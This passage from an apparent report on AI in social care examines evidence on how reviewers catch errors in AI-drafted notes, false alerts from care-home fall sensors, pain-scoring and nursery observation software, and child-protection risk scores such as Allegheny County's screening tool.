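The experiments that measure how many errors reviewers catch come from medicine. The newest is a preliminary study of a tool called CARE (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries. Without the tool, they found 50.4% of the omissions.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others directly, and for the rest told the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw automation bias when errors occurred. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to the hospital's own practice. A doctor can make many useful edits like these and still leave a false statement in place, so the amount of text a reviewer changes is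 a poor measure of how well they checked the draft.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Most physicians missed the false statements in the drafts, and they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which complicates the idea that reviewers fail mainly because they can't see what is absent.

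Reviewers have been much better at catching other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which may be why people spot it more easily than invented text that reads fluently.

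None of these experiments tested social workers reading notes of their own visits. Those social workers were in the room and usually know the family, which should help. But a visit can last far longer than a medical appointment, and a doctor checking a reply can at least see the patient's message.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a team files N notes a month and a share p of the drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers catch and correct a share d of those drafts, the number of faulty notes that enter the record is

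N × p × (1 − d).

In the Fox study, 31% of medical notes had a verified failure. At that rate, a team that files 400 notes a month would have 124 faulty drafts. If reviewers catch half of them, 62 faulty notes enter the record each month. If they catch 90%, about 12 do, and if they catch 30%, which is closer to the result for patient messages, about 87 do.

The values of d here are assumptions, since nobody has measured d for social work, and p comes from medical notes. If only one social work draft in ten had a serious error, the team would start with 40 faulty drafts, and catching half would leave 20. The formula still shows how much depends on the quality of the review. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 removes as many errors as switching to a tool that makes 80% fewer of them.

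It also leaves out two complications. First, a draft with two errors is safe only if the reviewer catches both. If she has a 50% chance of catching each one independently, she catches both only a quarter of the time. Second, reviewers differ. If half the team checks carefully and catches 90% of faulty drafts, while the other half skims and catches 30%, about 50 faulty notes get through each month, 43 of them from the people who skim. A manager in that position would gain much more from finding out who is skimming, and whether they have time to check carefully, than from reminding the whole team again to check.

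### What careful checking costs

A tool saves the time it would have taken to write the note by hand, minus the time spent reviewing and correcting the draft. For example, the note for a one-hour visit might take 45 minutes to write. At 150 words a minute, the conversation would produce a transcript of about 9,000 words, which would take roughly 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The writing time, the speaking and reading speeds, and the correction times below are all assumptions.

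| How the practitioner checks | Review | Correction | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft only | 5 min | 5 min | 35 min |
| Compares the draft with the whole transcript | 38 min | 10 min | −3 min |
| Listens to the whole recording | 60 min | 10 min | −25 min |

A team that files 400 such notes a month saves about 233 hours if staff only read the drafts, but loses 20 hours if they compare each draft with the transcript. The social workers who told Bruff that the tool saved them no time may therefore have been using it most safely. A council that advertises the 233-hour saving while telling residents that staff check everything thoroughly is counting the same hours as both saved and spent on checking.

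An AI draft saves more time when the document is long and slow to write, such as an assessment form, than when it is a short reply to a patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that compared AI replies with real ones, drawing on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of doctors at work in which reading time rose and reply time did not change.

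People can also feel that they are saving time when measurements don't show it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent measured savings across live pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened. This matters for social work, where much of the evidence on time savings comes from staff reports. In Dumfries and Galloway's pilot, staff reports and the council's data suggested savings of up to nine hours a week on administration. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that the council would repeat its original study of how staff spend their time after a full year of use, which should give better evidence.

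Scribes also add small tasks that the equation leaves out. In one comparison cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed four to seven steps to sign in and start the tool, and with most of the products they had to copy and paste the note into the record system.

Parker argues that councils should protect the saved time so that social workers can use it to review drafts, and should include this reviewing in any cost-benefit analysis. If a council instead raised caseloads to match a saving of 35 minutes per note, leaving staff five minutes for each draft, nobody could check more carefully without falling behind.

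### Aids for the reviewer

Some tools link each sentence of the draft to the moment in the recording that supports it. This should make checking much faster, because the practitioner can play ten seconds of audio instead of an hour. But she may assume the link supports the sentence and not click it.

A study of a related task offers some evidence for this worry. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without AI advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice was correct, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% if it did not. But when the advice was wrong, physicians resisted it only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. Audio links may work better, because checking a few seconds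 of one's own conversation takes less time than checking a citation to medical literature. To test this, a trial would need to plant errors in linked drafts and count how many people catch them. Even a perfect link would not show practitioners what the draft leaves out.

Practitioners need some other kind of prompt to notice omissions, and such prompts have been tested. Bedi and colleagues' tool highlights sentences in the source that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. Clinicians identified 60.3% of omissions with the tool, compared with 50.4% without it, and reviews took no longer. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that the tool highlighted but the clinician did not identify, so 60.3% is the better guide to what a reviewer would correct.

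The tool can also highlight a lot of text. It picked out 29% of the sentences in doctor-patient conversations, about 15 per conversation. In long hospital discharge records it picked out 66%, or about 236 sentences, so the clinician is more or less rereading the source. An hour-long home visit would probably fall in between.

*OmitEHR* (2026) tries to rank the most likely omissions so that a reviewer need check only a few. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them thought the omission mattered for 56.4% of the suggestions, and both did for 28.4%. These rates were about two and four times those of a more conventional AI checker, respectively. Still, neither clinician saw much value in nearly half the suggestions, and the test did not examine whether the suggestions help people write better notes.

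Reminding practitioners to look for anything missing probably helps less than giving them a list of facts to check. Fox and colleagues tried several ways of asking AI checkers whether a note had left anything out, and none detected omissions well enough to be useful. The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two methods that did this caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete ones. Both methods failed when the missing fact still appeared somewhere else in the note. People may not fail in the same way as software, but a list would also give them something definite to look for.

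A social worker can write down her main concerns before she opens the draft. Suppose she writes, "Worried about the stairs, the son's drinking and whether she is eating." If the draft does not mention the son, she has a good chance of noticing. This takes a few minutes, and she forms her own view before she reads the software's version.

Nobody seems to have tested whether forming one's own view first helps when practitioners check AI case notes. The nearest evidence is from medical diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with both arrangements than with conventional resources, so the trial does not show that the improvement came from forming their own view first. The case for doing this in social work rests more on keeping the judgement with the social worker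 than on any measured fall in errors.

The ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study found it less effort to tell the model what to change than to edit the text themselves, but doing so introduced new errors. A social worker who asks the tool to "make this less formal" should read the whole note again, because the model may have changed more than the tone.

Some organisations have a second person read a sample of the finished notes. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers check that records are personal to the child and family and don't look as though AI wrote them. That is a reasonable standard for style, but a false sentence written in a personal style would meet it. To find factual errors, the second reader needs the transcript or recording.

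*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows that reviewing a sample of notes is practical. In a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, and physicians rated 356 of them for hallucinations, bias and material wrongly included or left out. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The project did not test whether these reviews made later notes more accurate.

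Checking a sample of notes is mainly useful for estimating d. It removes few errors directly, because most notes are never in the sample. If the team with 400 notes has a second reader compare 40 signed notes with their transcripts, that reader should find about six faulty notes if the original reviewers catch half the errors, and about one if they catch 90%. At 38 minutes per transcript, this takes about 25 hours a month, roughly a tenth of the time the team saves by reading only the drafts. The second reader will miss some errors too, so the true number of faulty notes is likely to be higher. A council could get a cleaner measure by planting known errors in practice drafts during training, as Biro and colleagues did with physicians, and counting how many its staff find.

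## How monitoring tools turn observation into alerts

A practitioner who relies on a monitoring tool has no draft to check, so on a night without alerts she has to decide how far to trust that nothing is wrong.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's September 2026 guidance for adult care providers, sensors can now listen for disturbances, follow movement, switch on a light for someone getting out of bed, and track heart rate, breathing and temperature. Some measure changes in a person's walk that may be a sign of growing frailty. The guidance describes the benefits of sensors but gives no error rates.

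### From signal to alert

Each tool starts with a sensor, such as a microphone, camera or radar. Software reduces the signal to measurements called features. These might be the loudness, pitch and length of a sound, or how fast a person on camera dropped and how close they are to the floor. The software calculates how well the features match a pattern, such as a fall, and sends a message to a handset if the match passes a threshold. The alert helps the resident only if a member of staff then notices the message, goes to the room and gives the help needed.

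The threshold determines which mistakes the tool makes. If it is low, a cough can set off an alert. Raising it gives staff fewer pointless alerts, but the tool will miss some real falls. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a decision about care, even if it looks like a technical setting.

BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* describes a night-time system in six homes. Motion and audio sensors in residents' rooms pick up changes in sound, including choking, coughing and requests for help, and staff get alerts on handheld devices. Such a system has little to detect if a resident slides off the bed onto a thick carpet and lies still.

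The Nobi lamp hangs from a bedroom ceiling and uses cameras and radar to detect falls. When it detects one, it plays a spoken question to the resident. According to Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*, staff get a message and an image if the resident calls for help or does not respond. *AI Preventing 84% of Falls, Reducing NHS pressures and Empowering Care Teams*, a case study from TSA, the trade body for technology-enabled care, describes a more cautious rule, under which staff get an alert unless the resident clearly answers "no".

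Under either rule, a resident who insists she is fine could cancel the alert. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, is the main evaluation of the lamps and describes one resident who denied falling. Staff answered the alert and found the resident up and about, but the recording showed a fall. The resident was taking blood thinners, which make a head injury more dangerous.

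### Why most alerts can be false

A 40-bed care home has 280 resident-nights a week. Suppose that one of them includes a fall, and that the home's sensor catches 95% of falls and wrongly sends an alert on 5% of the other nights. On average, the weekly numbers are:

True alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

False alerts: 279 × 0.05 = 13.95

Staff get about 14 false alerts a week, or nearly 15 for each true one. When the handset buzzes, there is about a 6% chance that someone has fallen. Both error rates sound good, but most alerts are false because falls are rare. Each week there are 279 chances for a false alert and only one for a true one.

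A sensor that detected every fall would still produce 14 false alerts, but reducing the false alert rate from 5% to 1% would cut that number to about three.

The share of alerts that are false also depends heavily on whose rooms have the sensors. The Lancashire residents in Capstick and colleagues' evaluation averaged 1.85 falls each a month before the alerts went live. At that rate, 40 residents would have about 17 falls a week. If each fall happened on a separate night, the same sensor would send about 16 true alerts and 13 false ones. A supplier's results from high-risk residents are therefore a poor guide to how many of the alerts will be false in a home with few falls.

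Fourteen false alerts a week take only 70 minutes at five minutes each. By comparison, staff who look into 40 bedrooms three times a night make 840 checks a week, and nearly always find somebody asleep. The false alerts have a bigger effect on what staff expect. A care assistant who has gone to the same room on three nights because a man turned over will expect the same on the fourth, and may finish helping someone else first. This habit, known as alarm fatigue, is hard to break because she is usually right that nothing has happened.

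In July 2023, the NHS board for Lancashire and South Cumbria had this problem with low-cost radar sensors. Homes reported false fall alerts, significant alarm fatigue and extra work without enough benefit. The board then looked for a better product and chose the lamps. Staff still got some false alerts from the lamps, for example when cleaners worked in a room or a resident moved a leg over the side of the bed.

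### Alerts that nobody acts on

The system usually records when staff ignore an alert. After the lamps' alerts went live in Lancashire and South Cumbria, staff took an average of 2.99 minutes to reach a resident who had fallen, down from 11 minutes. The longest response was 362 minutes, so if the log is correct, a resident waited about six hours for help after the software detected the fall.

An investigator can see from such a log that the night worker didn't respond, but not why. She may have been with another resident, or had ten false alerts that night, or never learned to use the app. In Capstick and colleagues' survey, 22.6% of staff said they had received no training on the lamps. At Kendal Care Home, which the evaluators studied in detail, about half said they had received none, and most of these were care assistants. Trained staff were much more likely to feel confident about managing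 falls with the lamps, though this doesn't show that they responded better.

The NHS board used the response times more constructively. Every month, the supplier identified homes where responses had taken longer than ten minutes, and the board looked for training needs and pressures on staff. This is more likely to prevent slow responses than disciplining whoever was on shift.

### Harm without an alert

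When a sensor misses a fall, the system's log for that night looks the same as it would if nobody had fallen. If the home has stopped its routine checks, the manager has to answer for that decision and needs evidence to support it.

Sensors can miss falls for ordinary reasons, such as a poor connection. Before its alerts could go live, each Nobi lamp had to stay connected 99% of the time. A lamp that only just met this standard could be offline for about 100 minutes a week. Some staff reported that lamps had missed falls, and Capstick and colleagues thought unreliable wifi could be the cause.

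TSA's case study nevertheless states that the lamp detects 100% of falls. A home cannot check this from the lamp's own records, because they don't include the falls it missed. Even a home that finds every fall by other means would need a long time to test the claim. With one fall a week, it would have 13 in three months. A sensor that catches only 90% of falls would have about a one in four chance of catching all 13, so three months without a known miss is weak evidence that the sensor is safe to rely on.

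Most homes in the Lancashire evaluation kept their night rounds, although the same case study advertises the lamps as a way to eliminate these rounds. The lamps detect falls, which is only one purpose of a night round. The manager of Kendal Care Home explained that most of its lamps were in the dementia nursing unit, where staff had to go in anyway to make sure that residents were clean, dry, warm and comfortable.

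Homes were also reluctant to withdraw one-to-one supervision, and 89.4% of managers said they had not reduced it. One home tried, but the resident wandered out of the bedroom, the only room the lamp monitored, and fell. The home kept the supervision in place.

Some managers reported that residents slept better with fewer routine checks, but sensor data can also show that a resident needs more. In a study by Bayen and colleagues that the evaluation reviews, video of falls led staff to move furniture and to check high-risk people every hour at night instead of every two hours. Monthly falls dropped from 12 at the start to 2 at the end, although the study had no control group.

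A manager can therefore reasonably change the checks for one resident at a time, after working out what each check was for. The manager should write down the reason for the change and what staff must do when the sensor goes offline. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025) compares AI tools to a safety net that catches what staff miss. That comparison works only while staff still do the checks that the tool backs up.

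### Testing the 84% figure

A manager is more likely to cut checks if she believes a sensor prevents most falls. The most prominent such claim comes from Hartland House, a 31-bedroom home in Cumbria, where Nobi lamps reportedly cut falls by 84%. *New AI lamps helping reduce residents' falls in care homes in Cumbria* (ITV News, 2024) reported the figure after four months, when the NHS was already rolling out 500 lamps in the area. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance links to a case study with 84% in its title.

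TSA's case study is promotional. It links to product photographs and quotes the manager as saying that lamps "should be in every care home in the country". It doesn't give the number of falls before or after, or any comparison group, but it applies the 84% to all the 600,000 falls that it says UK care homes report each year, and concludes that the lamps could prevent 1,381 falls a day.

The pilot began in the eight bedrooms where residents fell most often, which probably makes the lamps look more effective than they are. People who fall unusually often in one period tend to fall less in the next, even if nobody does anything, because some of them were having a bad few months. A woman with an infection might fall six times in March and not at all in June. This effect, called regression to the mean, could account for some of the 84%, but nobody can tell how much without the counts.

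A controlled comparison would take residents or homes at similar risk, choose at random which get the lamps first, and count falls in both groups over the same months and by the same method. Counting is difficult because the lamps reveal falls that nobody knew about. In Suffolk, recorded falls went up after seven homes installed the lamps, and the evaluation attributed this to better detection. THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI enabled lighting with fewer falls related hospital admissions* publicised a more favourable result from the county.

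One solution is to install lamps for both groups and switch on the alerts for only one. But the lamps in the other group would record people lying on the floor without alerting anyone. The Lancashire lamps did this during an initial "learning mode", when the longest recorded response took 338 minutes. A trial could avoid this by counting serious injuries and hospital admissions, which appear in records whether or not the room has a lamp.

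The Lancashire evaluation is much better than the Hartland House case study, although it was not a randomised trial. The NHS board that funded the lamps carried it out with Lancaster University, using fall data from the supplier. The researchers compared falls in learning mode with falls after the alerts went live. Among residents who experienced both, falls dropped by about 32%, after adjustments for date and differences between residents. This result had no control group. Managers had also put the lamps in the rooms of people they thought most likely to fall, so regression to the mean may have contributed here too.

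For ambulance call-outs, Capstick and colleagues compared 57 homes that had lamps with 371 that did not. Relative to the trend in the other homes, total call-outs fell by 1.48 a month per home from an average of 6.58, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Trips to hospital fell by 0.84 a month from 3.56 (p = 0.040). The NHS had chosen the homes that got lamps partly because they had many call-outs, so some improvement was likely even without them.

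Fewer hospital trips are good for residents only if the avoided trips were unnecessary. Before the lamps, some homes called an ambulance whenever a resident on blood thinners had an unwitnessed fall. Staff can now watch the footage and decide whether the resident hit her head. This spares many people a needless night in hospital, but a future trial should also count head injuries that staff discovered late.

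A small controlled comparison of falls at Kendal Care Home covered 21 rooms with lamps and 80 without. Over the three months after the lamps were installed, falls increased throughout the home, but by less in the rooms with lamps (p = 0.034). The residents with lamps had fallen about twice as often before then, so the groups were not equivalent.

| Tool and place | Reported change in falls | Basis of the figure |
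|---|---|---|
| Nobi lamps, Hartland House | 84% fewer | Earlier falls, with no counts published in the case study |
| Acoustic monitors, ten North London homes | Up to 87% fewer | "Up to" means the highest result |
| Acoustic monitors, six homes in south-west England | 49.2% fewer | Earlier falls |
| Nobi lamps, seven Suffolk homes | More | Earlier falls, with better detection afterwards |
| Nobi lamps, Lancashire and South Cumbria | About 32% fewer | Same residents before the alerts went live |
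| Nobi lamps, Kendal Care Home | Smaller increase | 80 rooms without lamps |

The North London figure comes from The Care Home Environment's *Award-winning North London project sees falls cut by 87 per cent*. The headline omits the "up to" that appears in the article, which also gives a 56% drop for one home. In Dorset, the supplier Ally Cares reports fewer unwitnessed falls with its acoustic monitors and quotes a councillor who noted that results varied between sites.

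Capstick and colleagues also reviewed 29 earlier studies, reviews and reports on fall detection devices. Most found no significant reduction in falls. The three primary studies that measured how long people lay on the floor all found an improvement, though some of this evidence was weak too. A care home therefore has fairly good reason to expect sensors to get help to residents sooner, but less reason to expect them to prevent falls.

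### Sensors that follow a daily routine

In a person's own home there may be no care worker nearby, and the sensors often track slower changes. National Technology News' *Local councils using AI to help with social care* describes fridge sensors and connected kettles in the London Borough of Sutton. Software learns when someone normally opens the fridge or makes tea, and alerts family or carers if the pattern changes. The change could be an early sign of illness, or the person's daughter could be staying and making the tea.

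These systems need weeks of reliable data to work out what is normal for one person. This need was the main difficulty in *New and emerging technology for adult social care* (Glasby, Litchfield and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by BRACE, a research centre run by the University of Birmingham, RAND and Cambridge. The researchers studied a home sensor system under the invented name IndependencePlus. They interviewed 20 people at two councils and one care provider, and three more from technology companies and regulators.

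The sensors did not produce continuous data for long enough to deliver the expected benefits. Staff were unsure whether the data was reliable or precise enough to depend on for someone's safety, and the amount of it overwhelmed them. The researchers found no evidence of the expected savings from less staff contact. The devices were single-use, and only the supplier could install them.

The organisations had not chosen the system very carefully. Decision-makers often relied on word of mouth, the quality of the sales pitch and the look of the hardware. They also felt pressure from central bodies to invest in technology. They had not consulted care staff enough beforehand, so they had trouble finding suitable people to try the sensors. Consent was also difficult, because people with cognitive impairments were among those the system was meant to help most.

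The pandemic disrupted both the pilots and the research. Glasby and colleagues could not recruit anyone who was receiving care, and at one site they interviewed no care staff or family carers. The study is therefore good evidence of how organisations bought and used one system, but not of what it was like to live with the sensors. The technology may have improved since then.

Later work had not filled the gap by 2025. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues worked with three English councils for *Adopting and Embedding Home Sensors in Social Care* (2025). They described existing evidence as limited to feasibility pilots, not everyday use. RAND also described evidence on how these services work in practice as scarce in a policy brief.

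### Pain scores and what the carer adds

A tool that scores pain from facial movement usually runs only when a carer decides to use it, and the carer's own observations may make up most of the score. PainChek, one such tool, has 42 items for adults. The software scores nine of them from the face, and the carer answers the other 33. A total of six or less counts as no pain, and seven to eleven as mild pain. If the software finds five facial signs, the resident scores as having no pain unless the carer has noticed at least two other signs.

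Either the software or the carer could cause a wrong score. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, so the software may find few signs of pain in a man who is suffering. His carer might know that he grips the arm of his chair when his hip hurts, but an agency colleague who met him that morning might not. The score looks equally precise whichever carer did the assessment, so if the nurse who decides on pain relief sees only the total, she cannot tell how well that carer knew him.

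Used carefully, the tool could still help. A checklist may remind a busy carer to look for signs she would otherwise miss, and repeated scores could help a nurse see whether a painkiller is working. But staff should not take a blank record as a sign that the resident was comfortable, because it means only that nobody assessed the resident.

### Observing young children

In nurseries, by contrast, observation means watching a child play, noting what he does and says, and working out what this shows about his learning. The educator then plans what to offer him next. Some software now drafts the written observation from her brief notes or a photograph, or links it to outcomes in the early-years curriculum.

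Suppose a photograph shows a three-year-old lining up toy cars from smallest to largest. The software drafts a paragraph about sorting and links it to mathematics, which is a sensible reading of the photograph. But his educator knows that his parents brought a new baby home on Sunday, and that he lines things up when he is upset. The draft may describe the cars accurately and still miss that he is upset. Linking an observation to a learning outcome is an interpretation, even though it may look like filing in an app.

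The software also depends on what the educator chose to record. A quiet child who plays alone may appear in few photographs, and a drafting tool cannot supply what nobody observed. Faster writing could help if the educator spends the saved time with the children, but it could also encourage a nursery to ask for more observations.

Australia's national standard for children's education and care services treats observation as part of a continuing cycle. The Australian Children's Education and Care Quality Authority (ACECQA), which guides how regulators and services apply the standard, describes the cycle as observing, analysing learning, documenting, planning, acting on the plan and reflecting. Drafting software can do much of the documenting. If it also chooses the learning outcome, it is doing part of the analysis, where the educator's knowledge of the child matters most.

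Under ACECQA's national model code on images of children, educators should photograph children only with devices issued by the service. An educator who photographs a child on her own phone and uploads the picture to a chatbot for a quick write-up would already have breached the code by taking the picture.

England's statutory early years framework tells staff to use their knowledge of the child and their professional judgement, and does not require them to collect physical evidence of the child's progress. It also warns against assessment that takes staff away from children for long periods or creates excessive paperwork. A nursery that buys software to produce more observations may therefore be automating unnecessary work.

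The risk grows when an app uses the linked outcome to suggest next week's activities. The boy with the cars might get a counting game when he needed half an hour with an adult he trusts.

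## How risk scores and recommendations enter professional judgement

When a sensor sends an alert, a night worker can walk down the corridor and see whether someone has fallen. A practitioner can't check a risk score this way, because it concerns something that may happen over the next two years. She has to decide what to do about a family before anyone knows whether the prediction was right, and if she steps in, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

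The best-studied risk scores come from American child protection, where workers use them to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The software that produces them is much simpler than the language models that draft case notes, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse such as violence or sexual assault. The other reports, about four-fifths of the total, mostly concern neglect. For these, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves the recommendation. The tool's score informs only these discretionary decisions.

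According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the tool's developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, started with nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014. For each report, they had about 800 pieces of information that the county already held when the call came in. These covered the family's earlier contact with child welfare, benefits, the courts and mental health services.

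The first version predicted both another report about the child and a court order removing the child from home within two years. The county later stopped predicting further reports, because a family can be reported repeatedly without serious abuse or neglect, and the tool now predicts only removal. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". But removal is a court's decision, and many children are harmed without being removed.

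The same developers built closely related tools for counties in Colorado, using a method called logistic regression. The software multiplies each fact about the family (x) by a weight (b) learned from past cases, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The tool then sorts the probabilities into 20 bands, so a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10. In one Colorado county, the predicted chance of removal was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Even at the top score, slightly more than half the children would probably still be at home two years later.

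In Allegheny, the family's score is that of its highest-scoring child. If the score is between 18 and 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the system selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults, and regularly do. The worker who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot directly influence what she concludes in the home.

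The county was still using the tool in October 2026 and described it on its page as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have introduced similar tools, while Oregon dropped its own in 2022.

### Decisions made while the scores were wrong

Soon after the launch, a technical fault gave some Allegheny families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for certain facts, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether screeners notice a bad score, which nobody could ethically have tested by causing the errors on purpose.

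Researchers recalculated the correct risk scores and compared them with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but they chose different families. Among families whose correct score put them in the top category, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners used their own judgement as well as the displayed score. When the score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. The visits usually supported their concerns about the families whose scores were too low. Investigators opened a case for more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

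They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, although below the top scores an overestimate made little difference to their decisions. Of the children the tool wrongly labelled as "mandatory" investigations, 57% were still investigated. The label doesn't explain all of that figure, because some of those families had fairly high correct scores anyway.

The screeners had advantages that other users of a score may lack. They had listened to the call and could look up the family's correct history directly in the records. Many had also done the job for years without any score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than did colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results come from the tool's first 17 months,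 so they are weak evidence of what happens once most of the staff have never worked without it.

### Racial disparities with and without workers

Over half of the reports in Allegheny involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions workers made using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent the team a corrected dataset, and they repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected figures cover discretionary reports between 2015 and 2018.

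| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but only a slightly smaller one than workers had produced before it was introduced. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the score corrected workers' bias.

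The hypothetical rule also puts the tool at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it would require investigating every child rated as high risk, 58% of the total, which is more than the workers investigated in either group. A fairer comparison would keep the number of investigations the same. The tool alone had originally looked 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it looked 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

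Before-and-after comparisons also can't separate a tool's effect from other changes over the same period. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of work by two Stanford researchers, shows that the share of investigated neglect reports that led to an open case fell by 20% after the tool's introduction. But the share also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the tool didn't affect, so most of the drop for neglect reports probably had some other cause.

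In part of their study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) dealt with this problem by using the abuse reports as a control group. They measured the change in the gap between Black and white children for neglect reports and subtracted the change for abuse reports. Using this method and a simpler one, they found that the tool had cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. They could measure the gap in investigations only by comparing neglect reports before and after the tool was introduced. That gap fell by 3.3 points from 11.

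Two of the three authors developed the tool, but their study covers 2010 to 2020, a much longer period than Cheng's, and includes later versions of the tool. The county's summaries quote larger reductions from an earlier draft, 46% in the investigation gap and 73% in the removal gap, so the 2026 figures are the ones to use.

Most of the effect came from high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that investigations of the highest-scoring families rose for both groups after the launch, and slightly more for white children. Part of the gap may therefore have closed because the county investigated more white families. That is an improvement only if those children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues think they did, because fewer of the children whom screeners did not refer for investigation were later placed in foster care.

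### What happened in trials

None of this shows whether children are safer. In *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026), Grimon and Mills tested that with a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out each new report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could then look at a score from 1 to 20. Looking was optional, but they did so at least 73% of the time.

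The score summarised the family's history and did not use the new allegation. Given one child who was later removed and one who was not, the model would assign the first the higher risk about 76% of the time.

Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records, which the child protection agency doesn't control. They combined six measures, including injuries and visits involving drugs, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. A simple count of harm-related visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The benefit is plausible and would matter a great deal if confirmed,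 but the study needs to be repeated.

Oddly, the score helped teams choose better among families with similar scores. Teams with access to it did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on a larger share of the children they visited, up 5 percentage points from a base of 6%, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards.

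The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that separate the present concern from the family's past. The score may have saved them from piecing together the history, leaving more attention for what the caller had just said. Or it may simply have reminded them to think about history, whatever the number was. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

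The trial's evidence on race is weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. Among low-scoring families, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the tool, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The county's summary of earlier research lists a 56% cut in hospitalisation disparities from this trial as statistically significant. But the revised paper corrects an error in an earlier test, and the reductions in harm disparities are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

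Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the algorithm alone, investigating the same number of families starting from the highest score. They could not test this directly, because the law requires the county to investigate some allegations whatever the score. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, relying on it alone did no better than the teams using it, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than when workers decided without the algorithm.

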